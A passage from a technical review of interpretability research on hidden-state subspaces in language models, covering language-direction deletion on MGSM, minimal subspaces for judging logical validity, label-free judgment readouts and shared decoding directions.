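| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.1% / 47.9% | 29.7% / 35.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.2% / 60.8% | 44.8% / 46.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 45.9% / 49.4% | 24.0% / 29.6% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 41.5% / 47.9% | 32.8% / 39.5% |

On MGSM, ten directions captured between 24% and 46% of the variation at these layers. Using more directions captured more of the variation, with diminishing returns. For Qwen2.5 on MATH, DIFFPCA captured 47.9% with 10 directions, 56.5% with 20 and 74.0% with 100. A random subspace of 100 directions captured only 2.8%.

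The comparison with random directions makes the language directions look more distinctive than they are. Ten high-variance directions, which Punglia and colleagues found without language labels, captured 26.5% on MGSM in R1-Distill and 34.6% in GLM. Both figures are higher than MEAN-SVD's and lower than DIFFPCA's. Much of what changes in translation therefore lies along directions that vary a lot anyway. Translation also changes the wording and the number of tokens, so even the variation specific to translation doesn't reflect language alone.

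### Why retrained probes still work

Punglia and colleagues then deleted the directions completely from MGSM states and tried to identify the language with linear probes. Guessing would be right about 9% of the time. The table shows the accuracy of a frozen probe after deleting ten directions of each kind.

| Model | MEAN-SVD | DIFFPCA | High variance | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 44.1% | 36.4% | 100% |
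| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 29.6% | 18.6% | 100% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6% | 92.5% | 99.2% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7% | 49.4% | 29.1% | 100% |

Retrained probes still identified the language with over 99.7% accuracy in every setting, even after the deletion of 100 DIFFPCA directions.

This is consistent with how easily probes identify language in other models. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained linear probes to distinguish five languages in six models. On the input embeddings the probes did no better than chance, but after the first layer their average accuracy was between 93% and 99.8%, depending on the model.

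The result for MEAN-SVD is still surprising. Ten directions contain every difference between the eleven languages' averages, so deleting those directions makes the averages equal on the MATH problems used to find them. *LEACE* proves that no linear classifier can then do better than a constant guess on those problems. The retrained probes must have used differences between the languages' averages on MGSM that were not present on MATH. The two sets contain different kinds of problems, and the MGSM problems were translated by professionals, the MATH problems by machine.

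The capture figures also suggest that the directions transfer poorly. Capture was lower on MGSM in every model, even though Punglia and colleagues found the directions for that test using all 7,500 MATH problems, twice as many as for the MATH test. The probe results therefore show that ten directions found on one set of problems don't hide language on another, but ten might still be enough for MGSM if they were found on MGSM problems. Finding the directions on some MGSM problems and testing them on others would help to settle this.

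### Correct answers in the wrong language

To see how the edits affect answers, Punglia and colleagues applied them to Qwen2.5 while it solved MGSM problems. They edited the hidden states of the prompt but not those of the generated tokens. The reference setting shrinks the part of the state inside the subspace by 30% at each of layers 10 to 19 and amplifies it by 30% at each of layers 20 to 27. Each cut is much weaker than the full deletion in the probe experiment, but the cuts can accumulate. If all ten middle layers shared the same directions and added nothing along them, ten cuts of 30% would leave about 3% (0.7¹⁰) of the original part inside the subspace.

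They measured the share of responses that were correct (accuracy), the share in the language of the problem, and the share that were both (joint accuracy). The table shows the unedited model and the two MEAN-SVD edits that scored highest on accuracy and on joint accuracy. Half strength means half the reference setting's edit energy, a measure of how much the edit changes the hidden states.

| Edit | Correct | In the right language | Both |
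|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Ten directions, half strength | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| One direction, reference strength | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The ten-direction edit raised accuracy by 3 points, but that measure includes correct answers in any language. Of the 2,750 responses, about 81 more were correct after the edit, but about 242 fewer were both correct and in the right language. The share that were correct but in the wrong language, or in one that the scoring program couldn't identify, rose from 0.2% to almost 12%. Someone who asked a question in Swahili and needed an answer in Swahili would be worse off.

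The gain in accuracy may not reflect better reasoning. Punglia and colleagues cut responses off after 512 tokens, a limit that the unedited model reached on 79% of Telugu problems and 37% of Bengali ones. English usually needs fewer tokens than these languages to express the same content, so a model that switched to English could finish more of its answers. The edits changed the truncation rate by more than 5 points in 112 of the 407 combinations of edit and language.

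The one-direction edit is more promising, since it gained 1.6 points on joint accuracy, or about 44 responses. But it was the best of 37 configurations, which varied the method for finding directions, the number of directions, and the strength and type of edit. Only three of the 37 improved joint accuracy, while twelve improved accuracy. Punglia and colleagues chose the best configuration using the same 250 problems they scored it on, and they note that the gain needs confirmation on new problems. None of the 37 edits used random directions, so it is unclear whether the gain depends on editing language directions specifically.

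### Changing the prompt instead

Punglia and colleagues also tested whether changing the language of part of the prompt could raise accuracy without editing the hidden states. Each MGSM prompt contains eight worked examples, a problem and a cue for the answer. They left the problem in its original language and replaced the examples and cue with English or Chinese versions. The table gives the changes in percentage points, averaged over the nine other languages.

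| Model | English: accuracy / right language / both | Chinese: accuracy / right language / both |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | +1.8 / −64.7 / −40.5 | +3.4 / −95.5 / −58.2 |
| Qwen3, thinking | +1.9 / −80.4 / −65.2 | −1.7 / −77.3 / −63.2 |
| Qwen3, non-thinking | +1.4 / −72.4 / −53.3 | +0.4 / −50.9 / −37.9 |
| R1-Distill | +1.1 / −22.5 / −6.7 | +2.6 / −31.1 / −9.5 |
| GLM-Z1 | +6.5 / −76.8 / −55.7 | −0.3 / −72.8 / −52.8 |

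English examples raised accuracy in every case but always lowered joint accuracy. They raised accuracy more than Zhao and colleagues' edits did in Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and GLM-Z1, but less than half as much in R1-Distill (1.1 points against 2.4). Also translating the problem into English raised accuracy by 14 to 33 points, which shows how much better these models do in English.

Other work has found the same pattern. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah, 2026) cites earlier findings that models perform substantially worse when made to reason in the prompt's language instead of English. *LinguaMap* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B kept high accuracy on maths problems with mixed-language prompts, while the share of responses in the right language dropped sharply.

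The prompt experiment shows that gains as large as Zhao and colleagues' can occur without any improvement in the model's ability to reason in the original language. It does not prove that their gains came from switching languages. In Zhao and colleagues' main results on MGSM, the share of responses in the right language stayed about the same or rose, and Punglia and colleagues say that the two sets of experiments differ too much to use one to reinterpret the other.

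Switching the examples to English doesn't force a model to answer in English. When Punglia and colleagues added an instruction to answer in the original language, GLM's joint accuracy rose from 14.7% to 72.5%, compared with 70.4% for the ordinary prompt. In a second run with a different random seed, it rose from 15.5% to 72.0%, compared with 73.8% for the ordinary prompt. The instruction therefore reversed nearly all the loss in accuracy, but the two runs don't show an overall gain from English examples.

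Lasbordes and colleagues used a different method to improve reasoning in languages other than English. They trained separate versions of one model to reason in English and in five other languages, then copied middle layers from the English version into the others. This closed most of the gap with English, and the models still reasoned in the intended language.

### When losing the language is the aim

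Deleting language directions is less risky when the model produces a vector instead of an answer. In *Steering beyond Language*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) used language models to produce text embeddings, vectors that search engines compare to find texts with similar meanings. Llama-2-7B placed a sentence closer to an unrelated sentence in the same language than to its translation in 36% of comparisons.

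Their method for finding directions is close to DIFFPCA but doesn't scale the differences to equal length. They used 15 languages and deleted 14 directions at every layer from a chosen depth to the output. This improved five existing embedding methods by 6.0 to 7.3 points, averaged over 208 tests in 18 languages. Translation matching improved much more, with the simplest method's score rising from 44% to 97% on one benchmark.

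These scores measure search across languages, which the edit is meant to improve because such a search should ignore the language of a text. They don't show whether a retrained probe could still identify the language, or whether the edited model could still write fluently in the original language.

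## Logical inference: keeping or deleting one or two directions

Zhao and colleagues deleted language directions in the hope of improving reasoning. Kean and Boix-Adsera instead looked for the directions in the hidden state that a model uses to reason. Inspired by work on a human brain network that specialises in formal reasoning, they asked how few directions a model needs to judge whether an argument is valid, and whether other abilities depend on the same directions.

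### Learning the directions from a task

Kean and Boix-Adsera's method searches for a minimal viable subspace (MVS), the smallest subspace at a given layer that is sufficient for a task. It projects every token's hidden state at that layer onto k directions, the columns of U, around a reference mean, and then runs the remaining layers. Training adjusts U to minimise the KL divergence between the edited and intact models' predictions on the task. The researchers repeated this for different values of k and different layers, and scored each result by its recovery, which is one minus Jiang's relative drop (1 is intact accuracy and 0 is chance). The smallest k that reaches a chosen recovery is an upper bound on the MVS's dimension, because training may miss a smaller subspace.

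Bell's gradient method ranks directions by the effect of small changes to the state. MVS training applies the full edit, so the directions it finds reflect how later layers respond when almost everything else in the state has been removed.

Choosing directions by variance would give very different results, especially in Qwen3-8B. From layer 6 onwards, a single coordinate accounts for 99.98% of the variance around the mean, largely because of huge values at a few positions such as the first token. PCA would rank this coordinate first, but the late-layer subspaces that preserved logic overlapped with it no more than expected by chance.

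Large coordinates can also stall training. At layer 6 the KL divergence stuck at about 0.67 nats. This is close to ln 2 (0.69), the divergence when two answers get equal probability but the intact model is almost certain of one. Forcing two large coordinates into the subspace, without increasing k, reduced the divergence to 0.0034, so a search can fail even when k is large enough.

A third option is to compare average hidden states. Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, averaged the states for each of 18 reasoning concepts across prose, code and mathematical notation, and took the ten main directions in which the averages differed. They then swapped the parts of the state along those directions between two forms of the same problem. After the swap, 90 to 96% of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same, compared with 60 to 74% when they swapped high-variance directions.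 This is weak evidence that the ten directions carry reasoning, because swapping directions along which the states hardly vary would also preserve the output.

### Valid and invalid arguments

Each of Kean and Boix-Adsera's problems has a rule, a fact and a conclusion. The model has to answer 1 if the conclusion follows and 2 if it doesn't. With the rule "If the lamp is old, it is green", the four forms are:

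| Form | Fact | Conclusion | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | The lamp is old | It is green | 1 (valid) |
| Denying the antecedent | The lamp is not old | It is not green | 2 (invalid) |
| Affirming the consequent | The lamp is green | It is old | 2 (invalid) |
| Modus tollens | The lamp is not green | It is not old | 1 (valid) |

The answer depends on both which half of the rule the fact concerns and whether the fact affirms or denies that half, so the model has to combine the two. The word "not" alone doesn't determine the answer, because half of the rules have a negative second part ("it is not green").

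The data set has 10,720 problems in 14 templates, which express the rule in different forms, such as a conditional or a statement about sets. Kean and Boix-Adsera used 11 templates for training. They ran three tests of 256 problems each, on new problems in those templates, problems in the remaining three templates, and problems with nonsense words.

All problems share the same instruction, and valid and invalid arguments in the syllogism data come in the same formats. This avoids a common flaw, in which probes detect the format of a task rather than the type of reasoning. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes that distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive benchmarks with 100% accuracy in Qwen3-14B, but found that the probes had detected the benchmarks' formats.

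The control tasks include answering general knowledge questions from MMLU (reduced to two options), recalling words from a list, telling English from nonsense, multiplying one-digit numbers, and a text version of the Stroop test, which involves naming the ink colour of a word that names a different colour. Most of them also require an answer of 1 or 2.

### The two edits

The main results come from two directions at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B and one direction at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B. Accuracies are averages over the two models.

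| Test | Intact | Subspace deleted | Only subspace kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, new problems | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Logic, new templates and nonsense words | 0.97 | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.96 |
| Knowledge, word recall, Stroop, multiplication | normal | largely unchanged | at or below chance |
| KL divergence on Wikipedia text | 0 | close to zero | much higher |

Deleting the subspace therefore barely affected ordinary prediction. Keeping only the subspace preserved logical inference but made the model useless for almost everything else.

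Kean and Boix-Adsera deleted the same directions they had trained for keeping, so the directions hadn't been trained to hurt performance when deleted. A subspace that is enough for a task isn't always necessary for it, because the hidden state may hold a second copy of the feature, as in Jiang's example. Performance fell to chance after the deletion, which shows that the later layers had no other copy they could use. Only a retrained probe could show whether information about validity remained in the hidden state.

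An accuracy of 0.51 also means the models still replied with 1 or 2 almost every time, since any other reply counts as wrong. The deletion removed their ability to choose the right answer but left the answer format intact.

Mild damage could go unnoticed in the word recall and multiplication controls, because both models score 100% on word recall before the edit and one-digit products are easy for them. The MMLU score is an average over 59 sources, three of which test logic. If accuracy on those three fell from 80% to 50%, the average would fall by only about 1.5 points, so it can't show whether the deletion affects logic questions in a more natural setting.

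Preserving logical inference generally takes fewer directions in deeper layers, probably because early layers haven't yet combined the facts of the argument, so the subspace has to preserve all of them. Once a model has judged whether the argument is valid, a single number is enough to pass that judgment on. Probes could read validity almost perfectly by layer 21 in Qwen and layer 24 in Gemma.

### A judgment or the reasoning behind it

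Kean and Boix-Adsera describe their results as evidence of core machinery for logic, but if earlier layers have already computed whether the argument is valid, a subspace that carries only that result will pass both tests. The training target is little more than the odds of 1 against 2, which is one number per problem, and all the layers before the edit run normally.

The Qwen result fits this explanation, because a straight line separates valid from invalid arguments in Qwen's two-dimensional subspace. In Gemma, a two-dimensional subspace from about the same layer as the main result groups the problems by argument form, so some of the reasoning may still happen in later layers.

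The subspace could also carry the choice between the symbols 1 and 2, which has even less to do with logic. Kean and Boix-Adsera tested this by giving the models the same MMLU questions with the options labelled 1 and 2 or A and B. Before any edit, Qwen scored 80.5% with numbers and 79.9% with letters. Deleting the logic subspace from the last layer they tested reduced the score with numbers to 0% and left the score with letters unaffected. Guessing between 1 and 2 would score about 50%, so the model had probably stopped producing those labels. The contrast was weaker in Gemma, where accuracy fell in every format.

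Deleting the subspace at the middle layers did little harm to performance on MMLU when the answers were labelled 1 and 2, so those directions do not simply carry the labels. But Kean and Boix-Adsera relabelled only MMLU, and in the logic problems 1 always meant valid. A stronger test would make 1 mean invalid and check whether the same subspace still works.

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) looks for label directions in another way, using the gradients of the differences between answer-label scores. It splits a steering vector (a vector added to the hidden state to change behaviour) into the parts inside and outside the span of these gradients. Random vectors inside the span had a much weaker effect than the steering vector's part inside it, so overlap with the label directions isn't enough to predict an edit's effect.

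The choice of control tasks also matters because some resemble the logic task more than others. In MMLU and word recall, the model picks one of two options. In the logic task, it makes a yes-or-no judgment, as it does when telling English from nonsense, where 1 means English. When Kean and Boix-Adsera kept only two logic directions in Qwen, performance on the English-or-nonsense task recovered at layer 26, four layers before word recall. By that depth, the directions may carry yes-or-no judgments in general.

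The results for multi-step deduction are the hardest to interpret. In this task, adapted from the PrOntoQA benchmark, the model reads a list of statements such as "All cumps are plints" and judges whether a conclusion about a named individual is true. Deleting the subspace and keeping only the subspace both reduced accuracy. Deletion may hurt because longer deductions use the same logic directions, or because the answer is another true-or-false judgment. Keeping only the subspace probably hurts because one or two numbers per token can't hold a chain of categories. Qwen scored only 0.736 without edits, which leaves little room to measure either effect.

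In an earlier version of that task, false conclusions always named a category that was absent from the statements, so checking whether the word appeared there gave the right answer on all 800 problems. Qwen scored 0.998 on that version. Synthetic logic tests can therefore overstate even an unedited model's reasoning ability.

A search for directions that doesn't rely on a binary answer would give better evidence of machinery for logic. *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) derives its directions from pairs of reasoning chains, one in ordinary language and one in symbols. But it uses the subspace to steer models, so it doesn't show how much deleting the subspace would reduce utility.

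### Separating a judgment from its expression

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the problem of answer labels directly in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*. They asked models whether an answer was correct, whether one statement followed from another (entailment), or whether a response was safe. They then changed the instruction but kept the material the same, for example by asking whether the answer was incorrect.

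Their classifier, or readout, scores each final-layer hidden state h as wᵀh, where w is the difference between the average states for positive and negative cases. To find the directions tied to the wording of the answer, they took the hidden states for the same material under two different instructions, subtracted one from the other, and kept the main directions in which these differences varied. These directions span what they call the expression subspace, which had a median of eight dimensions. Finding it required no benchmark labels.

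A two-coordinate example shows how the method works. Let s be +1 if the proposed answer is correct and −1 if it isn't. Suppose the first coordinate of the state holds the judgment and the second holds the tendency to say "Yes".

| Question | State | Readout with w = (1, 1) | Readout with w = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | (s, s) | 2s | s |
| Is it incorrect? | (s, −s) | 0 | s |

The two states differ by (0, 2s), so the expression subspace is the second coordinate. Removing that coordinate from w makes the readout work for both questions.

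LEACE would not help here. If half the proposed answers are correct, the average state is (0, 0) for both questions, so there is no difference between the averages to erase. LEACE also made little difference in the experiments. Using it to erase which instruction the model received changed the readout's median AUROC on the negated correctness question only from 0.694 to 0.695, while removing the expression subspace raised it to 0.805.

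The next table gives mean AUROC.

| Judgment | Ordinary question | Negated question | Negated, expression subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.815 | 0.650 | 0.802 |
| Entailment | 0.866 | 0.504 | 0.827 |
| Safety | 0.903 | 0.480 | 0.891 |

Removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. About half of the squared length of the original correctness direction lay inside the expression subspace, so a direction trained with one answer format can succeed largely because of that format. The clearest case is Qwen2.5-14B on trivia questions. Negating the question left the model's own answers about as accurate as before (0.853 against 0.855), but the readout fell from 0.859 to 0.174 because it had tracked the answer "Yes", which meant incorrect under the negated question.

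These results do not measure whether utility is lost, because Jang and colleagues changed only the readout and left the model unchanged. Their readout gives the same scores as one applied to a stored copy of the hidden state with the expression subspace deleted. The effect of deleting that subspace inside a running model remains unknown.

Results at different depths offer some support for the claim about logic. Halfway through the models, reversing the meaning of the answer barely changed the readout's score, which was 0.786 for the ordinary question and 0.783 for the negated one. At 90% of the depth, the scores were 0.813 and 0.632. Swapping one pair of symbols for another did little harm at any depth. Layer 22 is about 60% of the way through Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, between these two depths. The logic subspace there may mostly represent judgment, but the depth results come from different models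 and tasks, so only reversing the labels in the logic problems could settle the question.

### Directions that many tasks share

In *DecodeShare*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a subspace shared across tasks. They collected hidden states while the models generated answers token by token, excluding those from prompt processing. They then subtracted each task's average and ran PCA on the combined data, keeping directions that accounted for at least 0.1% of the retained variance in at least eight tasks. At layer 10 of four models, this left 73 to 124 directions, or 2.0 to 2.7% of the hidden state's dimensions.

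Deleting 48 such directions during generation brought several benchmarks close to chance.

| Benchmark (chance) | Intact | 48 shared directions deleted | 48 random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (20%) | 53.3% | 23.1% | 53.5% |
| QASC (12.5%) | 48.9% | 13.7% | 49.5% |
| PIQA (50%) | 69.1% | 52.7% | 69.4% |
| StrategyQA (50%) | 49.6% | 52.8% | 49.6% |

The intact model was already at chance on StrategyQA, so it had no above-chance accuracy to lose. Across all seven benchmarks, accuracy fell by an average of 19.5 points. Using directions estimated from the prompt phase did not cause a comparable drop.

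The shared directions carry a lot of variance, so Shao and colleagues also tested the effect of deleting other directions that together removed about the same squared length from the state. Many of the earlier studies lack this control. In Llama-2-7B, deleting the whole shared subspace cut accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 51.7% to 21.7%, whereas accuracy was 54.0% after deleting 1,843 other directions. Deleting 15 times as many directions can therefore be harmless if the deletion avoids the ones that matter.

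They also tested whether the damage came from a few output directions. They split a 32-dimensional version of the subspace into three directions tied to reading out tokens and 29 others. Accuracy averaged 44.1% before deletion, 44.9% after deleting the three, and 27.3% after deleting the 29. This is evidence against the simple explanation that the damage at layer 10 comes from losing answer-label directions.

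Another of their tests is less informative than it appears. Restoring the deleted part at every edited step recovered 100% of the original multiple-choice answers that the deletion had changed, and restoring only the other directions recovered none. Both results follow from the design, because the deletion is the only change to the state at that layer. Undoing it recreates the original state, and restoring the other directions has no effect because they already have their original values.

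On one benchmark, restoring the shared part from a different question worked about as well as restoring it from the same question, so most of what the model had lost was not the answer to that question. It may have been a component that hardly changes between questions. The deletion is not centred, so it would remove any such component too. Repeating the deletion around the mean, as Kean and Boix-Adsera did for logic, would show how much of the collapse comes from losing that component.

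### Two thousand dimensions for one text

*Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space* (tailcalled, 2024) reports an experiment, posted on a forum, that needed far more directions. Llama 3 8B generated a short, repetitive passage about the meaning of life, and tailcalled collected vectors from all 32 layers while the model processed it. Tailcalled then ordered the directions by how much of those vectors they accounted for and kept the top n. The model assigned the passage its normal probability only when n reached 1,886 of 4,096.

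This edit does not project the hidden state itself. Each layer adds an update to the state, and tailcalled projected only the update:

output = input + P f(input)

where f(input) is the layer's update. Whatever the input already contains passes through unchanged, including the original token embeddings. The projection also applies at every layer, whereas Kean and Boix-Adsera edited one.

The length of the passage affects the count. tailcalled describes the data as containing one vector per layer and token. The passage has roughly 70 tokens, so there are about 2,300 vectors, which can't span more dimensions than that. A much shorter text would have needed fewer directions, whatever its subject.

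Matching the probability of the original passage didn't preserve the model's general ability to write either. With the same 1,886 directions, the model stayed on the subject of happiness but wrote ungrammatical sentences such as "We is the meaning of life."

Tailcalled had hoped that different subjects would use different directions. Across 1,291 generated texts, even the least-used direction was in about half or more of the subspaces, and the overlap between two texts' subspaces was close to that of random subspaces of the same sizes. Tailcalled described this as "kind of a null result" and noted that ordering directions by their importance to the predictions, or using KL divergence as the threshold, might change the result.

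Tailcalled's subspace of 1,886 directions, ranked by size, had to support the prediction of every token in a passage about happiness. Kean and Boix-Adsera trained their one or two directions to preserve a single choice between two answers, at a depth where the model may already have computed the answer. Because the tasks differ this much, the gap in counts doesn't show that logic is far simpler than the passage.
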